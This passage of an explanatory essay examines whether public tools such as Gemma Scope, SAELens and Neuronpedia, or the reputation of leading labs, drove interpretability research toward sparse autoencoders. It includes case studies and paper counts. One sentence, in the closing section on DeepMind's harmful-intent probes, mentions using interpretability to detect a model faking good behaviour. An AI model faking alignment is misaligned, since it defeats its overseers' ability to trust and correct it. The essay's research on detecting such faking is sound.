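The dates are a bigger problem for Potts's version. Interest had been building for more than a year before Golden Gate Claude, and Google DeepMind had already committed itself. Specialists had made up their minds by then, though the demonstration probably attracted people who had not been following the earlier work.

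### Laboratories that did not need the public tools

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all chose SAEs, although each had its own code and large private models. In June 2024 OpenAI published a paper on SAEs it had trained for GPT-4, though it released only the ones for GPT-2 small. If public tools were the reason people chose SAEs, organisations that did not need those tools should have chosen more varied methods.

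Google DeepMind's case is the best documented. In an April 2024 update, its interpretability team gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on SAEs. The team worked in JAX, Google's machine-learning framework, while TransformerLens and SAELens are written for PyTorch, so it had to write its own tools for reading and changing activations. One tool pauses the model at each marked activation so that the researcher can inspect or replace the value before the computation resumes. Another inserts the markers into the model's code when the program starts, so there is no need to maintain a separate copy. The team released the software as Mishax on 31 July 2024, the same day as Gemma Scope. It therefore worked on SAEs even though it had to do much of the work that the public libraries had already done for other researchers.

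This is strong evidence against the claim that researchers chose the technique because of public software. It is weaker evidence that the technique was a good choice, because the three laboratories read each other's work closely, did not decide independently, and could have made the same mistake. Google DeepMind's team modeled its updates on Anthropic's monthly ones, and several of its experiments replicated or adjusted Anthropic's training methods.

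The DeepMind update also shows that a laboratory with a large private model doesn't necessarily study it. The team ran all its experiments on relatively small base models, and said that finding safety-relevant features in them was probably not feasible. For its work on steering, it used GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019, because earlier steering research had used it. It chose the residual stream because Bloom and Cunningham's team had succeeded with SAEs there.

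That choice at least gave the team a baseline. A single latent for anger steered the model better than the existing vector, which researchers had made by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". For weddings, a steering vector made from the latents that looked relevant worked clearly worse than the one made from the original pair of prompts. A leading laboratory had thus compared SAE steering with a simpler method and published a mixed result a month before Golden Gate Claude, which attracted far more attention.

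### Probes were easier still

A second argument against the tools explanation is that probes were more convenient than SAEs. According to Barez and colleagues, research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, so by 2024 newcomers had a large literature to copy. Probes also needed far less compute and worked with the same libraries. If researchers had simply chosen the easiest method, they should have chosen probes.

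Those who think convenient tools narrowed the field can answer that a probe is easy to use only if you already have a question, whereas a ready-made SAE with dashboards lets you start by browsing. That probably matters to a student with little time and no hypothesis.

But SAEs weren't this easy to use in 2023. Anyone who wanted one had to train it, tune it, and work out what its latents meant, and a fair number of people did. They wanted to find concepts that nobody had thought to label, and they had a theory that implied those concepts were there. Convenience can explain why some later researchers took up SAEs, but not why the earlier researchers they followed did.

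### Which choices the tools could still explain

Critics can accept that the laboratories made SAEs popular and still argue that convenient tools led so many researchers to use them on GPT-2 small or Gemma 2. Outsiders could not examine the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, so even after the laboratories had convinced them that SAEs were worth using, they had to choose an open model and decide where in it to look. They could easily have made both choices based on which trained SAEs were freely available.

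The argument that convenient tools shaped research is stronger for the choice of model than for the choice of where in the model to train SAEs. Anthropic had its own reasons for moving from MLP activations to the residual stream in 2024. The residual stream's vectors are shorter, so SAEs take less compute to train on them, and Templeton and colleagues hoped the move would reduce the problem of features spread across several layers. A student who copied *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have picked the residual stream whatever the default in SAELens was.

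Before May 2024, however, copying Anthropic's best-known SAE paper would have meant studying MLP activations. Bloom's free SAEs for GPT-2 small were trained on the residual stream, and DeepMind's team cited them as one of two precedents for its own choice. DeepMind had its own software, but it still relied partly on a public release for evidence that the approach worked.

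## The case that shared tools widened the research

Defenders of shared tools think public releases often helped research, as Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small did at Google DeepMind. They think the tools brought in people who could not have trained an SAE, led them to questions nobody would otherwise have asked, and took little away from other methods.

The hardest claim to establish is that shared tools took little away from other research. Barez and colleagues survey many methods besides SAEs, including training-data attribution (tracing an output back to the texts that shaped it) and the study of how abilities emerge during training, so SAEs did not drive out everything else. But a method can get a chapter in a survey whether five people use it or five hundred, and a fellow who spends ten weeks on SAEs can't spend those weeks on something else. There is better evidence that the tools brought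 in new people and new questions.

### Testing SAEs without training them

The training costs that worried Lieberum and colleagues would also have made it hard for outsiders to show that SAEs did not work. AxBench, the benchmark that Potts co-wrote, tested Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It needed only a few of them, so training replacements would have cost far less than training the whole suite. The bigger advantage of using Gemma Scope was credibility, because if Potts and his colleagues had trained the SAEs themselves, defenders could have blamed a botched training run. That objection was harder to make about SAEs that Google's specialists had trained and enthusiasts were also using.

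Critics could measure the failures of SAEs partly because SAEs had better public tools than any other method. A technique available only inside one laboratory could have had the same weaknesses for years without any outsider measuring them.

Shared tools helped produce some of the negative findings about SAEs, but not all of them. Google DeepMind's negative results came from a team that could train any SAE it needed. The comparison between trained and random transformers required SAEs for models with random weights, which Gemma Scope does not include.

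Studies that use the same suite also share its faults. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced the successor to Gemma Scope, credits a newer training method called Matryoshka with resolving certain flaws researchers had found in the first suite. (Matryoshka training requires a small group of latents to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on.) Ten poor results from Gemma Scope would therefore not be ten independent results against SAEs. Defenders of SAEs can always hope that the next suite will do better, although critics can now test that with little effort.

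### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

The best-documented discovery from a public suite came from research on hallucination, in which a model fluently states falsehoods. When asked about a basketball player who doesn't exist, a chat model may admit that it has no information or invent a date of birth. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to look for what inside Gemma 2 determines which response it gives.

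The lead authors, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, were at universities in Barcelona and Zurich and did the work during MATS. The suite was meant for outsiders like them, though their two co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped make it.

They collected the names of players, films, cities and songs, and asked the 2B and 9B models for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between. They then read the residual stream at the last token of each name and recorded which latents were active. For latent $j$ and names of type $t$, the score for detecting unknown names was

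$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t},$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of prompts on which the latent was active. Because they wanted a latent that worked for every type of name, they ranked latents by their worst score across the four types. A latent that scored 0.9 for players, films and cities but 0.1 for songs would lose to one that scored 0.5 for all four. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The search for known names used the same score with its sign reversed.

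The search covered every layer, which meant about 426,000 residual-stream latents for the 2B model, even at the smaller of Gemma Scope's two standard widths. Ferrando and Obeso didn't have to train any of them. The best latents were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, one was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

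To test whether the model used these directions, the team steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. They added vectors about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. Adding the unknown-name direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every type of name, and made the model decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but the steered model invented an answer. When the team edited the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. They found similar but weaker patterns in Gemma 2 9B and, using Llama Scope, in Llama 3.1 8B.

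Google had trained these SAEs on the base model, which lacks the chat training that encourages Gemma to decline questions it can't answer. The chat training therefore seems to have reused a signal the base model already had. The team also traced part of the mechanism. Adding the unknown-name direction made the later attention heads that normally fetch facts about a name attend less to that name.

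DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists entity recognition among the unexpected phenomena that interpretability has discovered. "Unexpected" is fair, but Ferrando and Obeso found the latents involved through a targeted search. They labelled names as known or unknown and looked for latents that matched the labels. They could have trained a probe on the same labels, and they cite earlier work in which probes on the activations for a name gave a good indication of whether the model could answer questions about it accurately. In the refusal test, they compared their latents with ten random ones, which shows that the chosen latents are special but not that an SAE was the best way to find such a direction.

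The SAE still made a real contribution. It was trained without labels, yet it had already learned single latents for a distinction that holds across films, songs, cities and athletes. A probe trained on the labels would have shown only that the distinction was recoverable.

Critics can reply that a tool may let more people in and still narrow what they study, and this project shows some signs of that. The team chose its own question, but the supply of SAEs largely determined which models and layers it used to answer it. The team used the default sparsity for each layer, the one available on Neuronpedia. Later in the paper, they looked for signs of uncertainty in chat models. Gemma Scope had no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so they used one that Bloom had trained for a single layer of the older Gemma 2B chat model. In it they found a latent that separated right answers from wrong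 ones with a score of 73.2, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For the 9B chat model, they examined the three layers that Gemma Scope covered.

### Circuit tracing leaves the laboratory

In 2025, public tools began to make a different kind of question easier. An attribution graph is a map of how a model arrived at one particular prediction. It uses transcoders, which imitate the MLP layers, and draws an arrow wherever one latent contributed to another or to the output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of the arrow from a source latent $s$ to a target $t$ as

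$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in the target's input for each unit of that activation. If the source has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. The sums work out exactly only if the software holds the attention pattern fixed, so the graph leaves out why the model attended where it did.

Anthropic had developed circuit tracing on its own models, and on 29 May 2025 it released software for using the method on open ones (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library, and Neuronpedia's developers built a web page where people can generate graphs without writing code. Users can also change a latent's activation and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

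Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write in *circuit-tracer* that many libraries could train SAEs and transcoders but few could assemble the latents into circuits, and that "as a result" there were many studies of single latents and few of circuits. This explanation, from people who build tools, is close to the streetlight charge, but it is also a fairly good argument for building more tools. If missing software kept researchers away from circuits, new software should draw some of them back. Their library can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work, and needs only one prompt where older methods needed a dataset.

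Other groups soon extended the approach. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* repeated it on GPT-2 small. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applied transcoder circuits to models of biological cells, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applied them to the image generator FLUX.1. The *DifFRACT* team also trained SAEs and transcoders with the same architecture at six places in the image model. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' errors were similar to or slightly smaller than the SAEs'.

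However, these projects trained their own transcoders and may owe more to the published method than to any software. Neuronpedia is a clearer example of one tool leading to another. It has since added software from the OpenMOSS group that extends the graphs to attention.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind announced its second suite on 19 December 2025, about nine months after deprioritising SAE research. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes tools for ten models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters.

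| Tool | Sites | Models |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream, at every layer | All ten |
| Transcoders, with and without a linear shortcut | The MLP at every layer | All ten |
| Crosscoders, which look for latents spread over several layers | Four layers jointly | All ten |
| Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers | The MLPs of all layers jointly | 270M and 1B |

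The single-layer SAEs come in widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, with more choices at four layers of each model. The linear shortcut in a transcoder reproduces the simple part of the MLP's computation, which leaves the latents for the rest. According to the announcement, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope.

The team put a lot of effort into Gemma Scope 2 even though, as *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains, it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs. It hoped that these tools would still be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues add that they were responding to a surge of work using SAEs to study models' behaviour and circuits, and that the quality of research with the first suite had encouraged them. They could also adapt their existing training code, which must have made the decision easier.

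The two positions are consistent. The team had concluded that SAEs did not justify the field's level of investment, but SAEs may still be worth using even if they are no longer worth improving, especially once someone else has paid for them. The new list of open problems reflects the team's change of view. About half the problems on the first Gemma Scope's list were about SAEs themselves, compared with eight of 22 on the second, by a similar count. The team also writes that it is less excited about new SAE designs. One of the eight problems is whether SAEs can be measured against simple baselines on practical tasks, which the team still listed after its own disappointing results.

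The second suite also removes some of the constraints of the first. Ferrando and Obeso would not have had to switch to an older model, because every Gemma 3 SAE has a version for the chat model. But for the most popular kind of project, finding latents connected with a behaviour, the team recommends using SAEs at a subset of layers in the residual stream, which is already the most popular site.

### Llama, Qwen and the default model

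A suite of tools for one model family tends to make that family the default, even for competitors. Anthropic's circuit-tracing release used Google's transcoders from the first Gemma Scope for its graphs of Gemma 2 2B. The documentation in a packaged copy of the *circuit-tracer* library still opens with a Gemma 2 2B example, partly because the model runs on the modest graphics cards that Colab provides.

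The choice has widened, though. The same documentation lists transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and all of Gemma 3. Hanna and Piotrowski supplied the ones for Qwen3-4B in August 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-4B* page. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, released its own suite, Qwen-Scope, in 2026. Deng, Wang and colleagues describe it as 14 groups of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. A student can now often test a finding outside Gemma without training anything, as Ferrando and Obeso did with Llama Scope.

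Covering more model families does not necessarily mean covering more sites within a model. For example, the Qwen-Scope SAEs on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page are for the residual stream. The default choice of model also does not depend entirely on ready-made components, since the vision-language project trained its own transcoders on its own dataset and still chose a Gemma model.

Researchers who know what they need can sometimes do without an official suite. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* describes SAEs trained on coding text for all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Their latents were intended for use in training a draft model, a small model that guesses a larger one's next tokens to speed it up. Each SAE was trained on only 110 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope. Defaults have more influence on people who don't yet know what they need.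 Many of them learn the subject from ARENA, whose course material was due to switch from the first Gemma Scope to the second.

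## How concentrated the work was, and whether tools caused it

Showing that researchers concentrated on one technique, one site and a few small models would require recording what each paper in a defined set studied. Nobody seems to have published such a count for SAE research. The nearest equivalent is a count of papers on grammar in language models, and the next best evidence is toolmakers' lists of what they have built.

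### A count from research on grammar

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on what transformers know about syntax. They searched Google Scholar, followed the references in six earlier reviews, and included papers that appeared through July 2025. They recorded each paper's models, languages, methods and grammatical topics, which gave them 3,074 separate results.

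About 30% of the results concern BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT and its variants account for 58%, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT) for 62%. The reviewers think BERT became so popular because it was available early, performed well and suited many kinds of question. The first reason would mean researchers chose BERT for convenience, but the other two are good reasons to study a model, and these percentages don't show how much each one mattered.

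Their remark about topics is more relevant to the claim that convenient tools narrowed research. Researchers mostly studied parts of speech, subject-verb agreement, and other formal patterns, which are "relatively easy to get at with current NLP [natural language processing] tools." They paid much less attention to patterns such as negation and ellipsis, where grammar interacts with meaning.

Researchers who look inside language models had therefore already concentrated on a convenient model before they took up SAEs. SAE software didn't start this habit, though it may have given them something new to concentrate on.

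The percentages depend heavily on what is counted. If each result counts separately, a paper that tests ten models on ten patterns has 100 times the weight of a paper with one finding. In part of the accuracy data that Graichen and colleagues analysed, one study supplied 77% of the results on agreement.

Counts of methods also depend on which papers the reviewers included. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the wider field, lists SAEs, transcoders and steering vectors, but not linear probes, among the methods that qualify a paper for inclusion. A count based on a collection chosen that way would show many SAEs partly because the reviewers selected for them.

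Page counts in a survey are an even worse measure of how many people use a method, because a method with many variants and known failures takes longer to explain. Barez and colleagues give SAEs about nine of some 120 pages of main text, the same as training-data attribution, and give probes about five.

### Forty models on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia listed 40 models in October 2026, up from 11 in early 2025. The base and chat versions of a model sometimes have separate entries, so the count depends on whether they are treated as one model or two.

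| Maker | Every entry | Base and chat versions merged |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemma) | 18 | 11 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 |
| Meta (Llama) | 3 | 2 |
| Allen AI (OLMo) | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 |
| EleutherAI (Pythia) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 32 |

Gemma leads with 45% of the list if every entry counts, but Qwen leads with 38% if versions are merged. Either way, two model families make up nearly three quarters of the list. The tools therefore cluster on a few families, but the stronger claim that Gemma is everyone's default depends on how entries are counted.

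The charge that the models are small is also only partly true, since at least ten of the 40 have 20 billion parameters or more. In early 2025, the company Goodfire released an SAE for the largest Llama model on the list, which has 70 billion parameters, and another for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most of the other large models arrived later, so a newcomer in 2024 did have mainly small ones to choose from.

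The list has several biases as evidence about research. GPT-2 small and DeepSeek-V4-Flash count as one entry each, though researchers have had years to write papers about GPT-2 small. Entries stay on the list after researchers lose interest. Makers have to fill in a form to get their SAEs listed, and Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs* describes the upload process as "somewhat manual", so the list omits SAEs whose makers never applied or whose format was too awkward to handle.

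The same biases affect a count by method. About 23 of the 35 releases that Neuronpedia listed consist mainly of SAEs, but a large majority was to be expected because Lin had rebuilt the site for SAE research. Releases also differ enormously in size. Gemma Scope and a single SAE for one layer of Qwen2.5 7B each count as one release. Neuronpedia's documentation page *Sparse Autoencoder* therefore distinguishes a set, whose SAEs all use the same method at the same kind of site, from a release, which may contain several sets.

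### Residual streams and attention outputs

The first Gemma Scope has SAEs for three sites, with 159 for the residual stream, 136 for attention outputs and 136 for MLP outputs. These figures count one SAE for each combination of model, layer, site and width, and ignore versions that differ only in sparsity. The residual stream's share is 37%, slightly more than the third it would have in an equal split.

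Two other suites, by contrast, cover only the residual stream. Decode Research, the organisation behind SAELens, lists 128 SAEs for one of Alibaba's models on the tool's documentation page *qwen3.5-27b*. There are two for each of 64 layers, at different sparsities, so the rule counts them as 64. David Chanin, one of SAELens's developers, released four sets in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* (2025), covering Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B.

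The answer therefore depends on whether one counts individual SAEs or suites. Google's suites contain so many SAEs, spread evenly across sites, that they dominate any count of individual SAEs. If each suite counts once, the residual stream is by far the most common site, because teams that cover only one site tend to choose it.

Neither count measures use. But attention outputs were still the least studied site, according to Barez and colleagues, more than two years after Google released attention SAEs for every layer of two popular models. If a shortage of SAEs had kept people away, the gap should have narrowed substantially by then.

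The tutorials' defaults could still account for the pattern, and so could the technical advantages of the residual stream.

Interpretability research was probably concentrated on a few techniques in 2024, and on a few sites within models throughout. It was also concentrated on a few models in 2024, but has become less so since.

### What each explanation predicts

If convenient tools caused the narrowing, research topics should shift when the available tools change, whereas if the reputation of a few laboratories caused it, topics should shift when those laboratories publish something or change their minds.

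| Event | If tools led | If reputation led |
|---|---|---|
| A prominent group publishes a method without software | Outsiders mostly wait | Outsiders start at once and write their own code |
| Someone releases a suite for one model | Work moves to that model | Work on the technique grows on many models |
| A prominent group loses faith, but its tools stay online | Work continues | Work falls |

For the first row, the history favours reputation and ideas over tools as the explanation. Researchers outside the large laboratories trained their own SAEs in 2023, before public suites existed. The other two rows are harder to judge, partly because the same people often supplied both the tools and the prestige.

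Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small show why it is hard to separate the influence of free tools from that of leading laboratories. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* acknowledges that they came out of a project mentored by Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, and that Bloom had advice from Anthropic. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* then cited those SAEs as a reason to study the residual stream. Anyone who chose the residual stream that spring could have been influenced by the free SAEs, by Google DeepMind's example, or by its view of those SAEs. Goodfire made its own tools, but it too started from the way Anthropic had set up its SAEs in April 2024.

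Researchers also choose a model because an earlier paper used it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study of how models handle statements that contradict what they have learned. It used GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, loaded through TransformerLens. A replication has to use the models in the original, so a count of models that included this paper would overstate the influence of TransformerLens. The researchers also added Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the finding held more widely, which suggests they were not just choosing convenient models.

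Tools can also follow demand. In 2025 Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* announced support for Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand". If more papers on that model appear afterwards, the new dashboards will have helped, but people already wanted to study the model before the dashboards existed. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the dashboards' effect.

### Before and after Gemma Scope

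The release of Gemma Scope in July 2024 is a poor test of whether tools caused the concentration, even though it made a very large number of free SAEs available on a single day. Google released Gemma 2 2B that same day, so people had never studied the model without its SAEs, and nobody can say how much attention it would have attracted on its own. The 9B model had been out for about five weeks, which is too short to measure anything.

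A comparison with other research from the same period would work better. Let $g_{\text{SAE}}$ be the share of SAE papers that use Gemma 2 2B, and let $g_{\text{probe}}$ be the share among papers that use linear probes. If people chose the model because it was small, recent and good, both groups should have adopted it to a similar extent. The difference

$$g_{\text{SAE}} - g_{\text{probe}}$$

then estimates how much the ready-made SAEs added. If the shares were 40% and 15%, for example, the suite would account for about 25 percentage points. The estimate would be a little low, because people who came for the SAEs often trained probes on the same model as a baseline. Such a study would take a few weeks of reading papers, and it would settle more than the whole exchange of recollections has.

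Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page shows when people stopped building SAEs for that model, the previous default. It dates five sets of SAEs to the months from February to July 2024, about one a month. The next two entries, from November 2026, are not SAEs. One covers the model's own neurons, and the other uses independent component analysis, an older way of splitting data into parts.

The timing fits the tools explanation, since SAE building on GPT-2 small stopped the month a model with better tools appeared. But GPT-2 small was already five years old and had more SAEs than most people could use. Its SAEs also stayed online, and it still took the least compute to run. If researchers stayed wherever tools were available, some SAE builders should have stayed with GPT-2 small. They seem to have preferred a newer model with a good suite of SAEs to an old one with several suites, a reasonable choice.

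Chanin's choice in April 2025 is more suggestive. He trained his own SAEs, so he didn't need a model that already had some, yet three of his four sets are for Gemma 2 models. One plausible reason is that a new SAE is easier to judge when there is an established one for the same model and layer. If so, public SAEs influence the choice of model even among researchers who train their own, though this influence isn't obviously harmful.

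### March 2025

Potts dates the end of the SAE craze to 26 March 2025, the day Google DeepMind's team published its disappointing results. The existing SAEs and dashboards still worked and prices had not risen, so convenience cannot explain a sudden change of opinion. If opinion turned as abruptly as Potts remembers, that is good evidence that reputation drove enthusiasm for the technique.

But people may have changed course because they learned something. Potts finds the change irrational because earlier negative results from outsiders, presumably including his own January 2025 benchmark, had made so little difference. A reasonable person could still give more weight to negative results from insiders.

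Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that SAEs are useful and that they are not. An outside critic would report failure with a probability of 0.9 if SAEs are useless, and 0.5 if they are useful, because the critic might have used them badly. A team that has spent years on SAEs would report failure with a probability of only 0.6 if they are useless, since it might keep trying, and 0.1 if they are useful. The reader's probability that SAEs are useless should then be

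$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5} \approx 0.64 \quad\text{after the critic's report,}\qquad \frac{0.6}{0.6+0.1} \approx 0.86 \quad\text{after the team's.}$$

The figures are made up, but the ordering seems right for this case. When insiders admit something against their own interest, the admission is evidence, so researchers who followed them were not necessarily just deferring. Also in March 2025, by Potts's account, Anthropic seemed to move from SAEs to transcoders and related methods. Two prominent groups therefore changed course at almost the same time, and the record gives no way to separate their effects.

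Use of SAEs may have grown even as opinion of them fell. Google DeepMind's team gave a surge of work with SAEs as one reason for releasing Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. The tools explanation predicts that researchers would keep using SAEs after the leading groups had lost enthusiasm for them, because everyday use would depend more on whether a method was available and worked well enough than on its reputation.

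The team gave no figures for this surge, however, and the makers of a suite are more likely than anyone to notice its users. The missing evidence is a quarterly count of papers that load Gemma Scope and a similar count for probes. Without the second count, even a clear rise in SAE papers could just reflect the growth of interpretability as a whole.

Research on syntax went through a similar change, for which counts are available. In 2022 the computer scientist Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique of probing. According to Graichen and colleagues, the number of studies that probed BERT-like models then fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Probes had not become harder to train, so criticism appears to have reduced the use of a method that was still very convenient.

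This case also lacks a control. The number of papers on syntax in general peaked in 2022, and researchers were moving from BERT-like models, which read text in both directions, to models that predict the next word. Some of that drop of 16 studies would have happened without the critique. If other kinds of study on BERT-like models also fell by 59%, the critique may have had no effect. The reviewers describe growing awareness of probing's limitations only as a possible cause of the method's decline.

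Neuronpedia's later releases support the view that toolmakers follow laboratories. The first three featured releases it listed in October 2026 were a Jacobian lens, a browser for attention heads, and a method that translates activations into text. All came from Anthropic, and none was a suite of SAEs. The site that had done the most to make SAEs convenient was now making Anthropic's newer methods convenient instead. Such software probably helps a research trend last and spread more than it helps start one.

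### Chips, genes and a search experiment

Other sciences have better evidence on how convenience shapes research. The best-known argument from computing is *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. She argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential ideas by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at the vast numbers of matrix multiplications that the networks needed. Neural networks became dominant only after researchers began to run them on graphics chips in the 2000s and 2010s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in images. A year later, another group did comparable work with a few machines full of graphics chips.

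Hooker's evidence is historical, so it has no control either. But her argument fits Anthropic's choice of SAEs over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms. Anthropic chose SAEs partly because they were easy to scale, and an SAE consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which modern chips are best at. Hardware may therefore have led researchers to choose SAEs over other ways of finding a sparse dictionary. It can't explain why they preferred SAEs to probes, which need even less computation.

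The analogy also fails on cost. Designing a new kind of chip takes years and a great deal of money, so a field can stay stuck for decades. Potts estimates that training another Gemma Scope would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and Neuronpedia went from 11 models to 40 in under two years. Since new tools can be made this cheaply, the existing ones shouldn't determine for long which methods researchers use.

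Biologists have measured a more persistent concentration in research on genes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and most research concerns roughly 2,000 of them. In *Large-scale Investigation of the Reasons Why Potentially Important Genes Are Ignored* (2018), Thomas Stoeger and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the number of papers on each gene from more than 400 physical, chemical and biological properties. A small set of these properties predicted the numbers quite well. Many of the predictive properties, such as high activity in the cells that laboratories commonly grew, had made a gene easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s.

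Those methods improved long ago, but researchers still mostly study the same genes. Stoeger and colleagues also found that young researchers who worked on little-studied genes were about half as likely to later lead their own laboratories. Genes that were once easy to study thus came to have more literature, researchers and funding behind them, which made them a safer choice for the next student.

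The career incentive also applies in interpretability, where a fellow with ten weeks has similar reasons to choose a well-known model. But early choices of what to study have a much less lasting effect than in genetics, because genes stay the same while language models go out of date. Makers of SAEs abandoned GPT-2 small within months. Biologists can also identify neglected genes because they have some independent evidence of which genes matter for disease. Interpretability researchers have no comparable evidence of which layers and sites matter most in a language model.

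It would be worth copying this design to predict the number of interpretability papers on each open model from its size, licence, release date and performance, and then test whether support in TransformerLens or a public SAE suite improves the prediction. With only a few dozen models, the results would be rough. A correlation also wouldn't show that tool support led to more papers, since toolmakers prefer models that they expect to be popular.

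An experiment can avoid that problem by deciding at random who gets the convenient information. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) had people search among several options of unknown value. Some groups learned the true value of one option in advance. When that option was middling, these groups were less likely to find the best one than groups that had received no data.

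It seems odd that accurate information could do harm, but a small example shows how. Five researchers can each choose one of five projects in each of ten rounds, and everyone sees everyone's results. One project pays 10 a round, one pays 6 and three pay 1, but nobody knows which is which. If all five choose at random in the first round, the chance that somebody finds the best project is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$, and they can then all switch to it. Each researcher's average total is therefore at least

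$$3.8 + 0.67 \times 9 \times 10 \approx 64,$$

where 3.8 is the average payment in the first round, and the sum ignores everything that the unlucky groups earn later.

Now suppose somebody tells them which project pays 6. An untried project pays $(10 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3.25$ on average, so anyone who cares only about the next result will choose the known one. All five collect 6 in every round, finish with 60 and never find the best project. Impatience causes the damage, because the information would help them if they agreed to let one person explore while the others kept to the known project.

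SAEs in mid-2024 resembled the project that pays 6 in that they had visible, attractive results, while most alternatives for exploring a model without labels had no track record. Deadlines also made researchers impatient. The comparison fails if SAEs were the best option available, because groups benefit when the information points to the best project. Paper counts and release dates can't show whether SAEs were the best option. That requires testing SAEs and their rivals on the same task.

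## Google DeepMind's test against linear probes and its 2025 decision

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built the first Gemma Scope without a good way to tell how well its SAEs worked. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so the team could not check the latents against one. The team saw far more structure in the latents than chance would produce, but the ones that activate on an arbitrary sentence typed into Neuronpedia often have no clear explanation.

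Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on a task that matters outside interpretability and compared them with an obvious alternative, the linear probe. They published the results on 26 March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as ambitious as finding out whether a model is faking good behaviour, they should already make something new possible. The team would have been encouraged even if SAEs had only come close to a well-made baseline, as long as they worked in a clearly different way.

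### The bet on a few latents

The task was to detect user prompts with harmful intent, meaning those that ask the model to do or enable something harmful. Probes, unlike SAEs, train on labels, so the team expected probes to do better on prompts like those in the training set. It hoped SAEs would do better on prompts of a different kind, called out-of-distribution data.

Some patterns a classifier finds in its training data are noise, accidents of those particular examples, and enough data gets rid of them. Others are spurious correlations, such as punctuation. If every harmful example ends in a full stop and every harmless one in a question mark, a classifier that relies on punctuation will be perfect on new examples from the same source but fail elsewhere. Only the true signal, such as a request for help in hurting someone, carries over to new kinds of data.

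A linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, so it has plenty of room for faint spurious cues. Researchers call it a dense probe because it uses every entry of the vector. The team's alternative was a sparse probe,

$$p = s\Big(\sum_{i \in S} u_i z_i + b\Big),$$

where $S$ is a set of $k$ latents, $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $u_i$ is its learned weight. Suppose that latents stand for concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of them. A probe limited to a few latents should then settle on the important ones and have no capacity left for anything subtler. It should lose less than a dense probe when the data changes.

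### Disguised prompts and innocent ones

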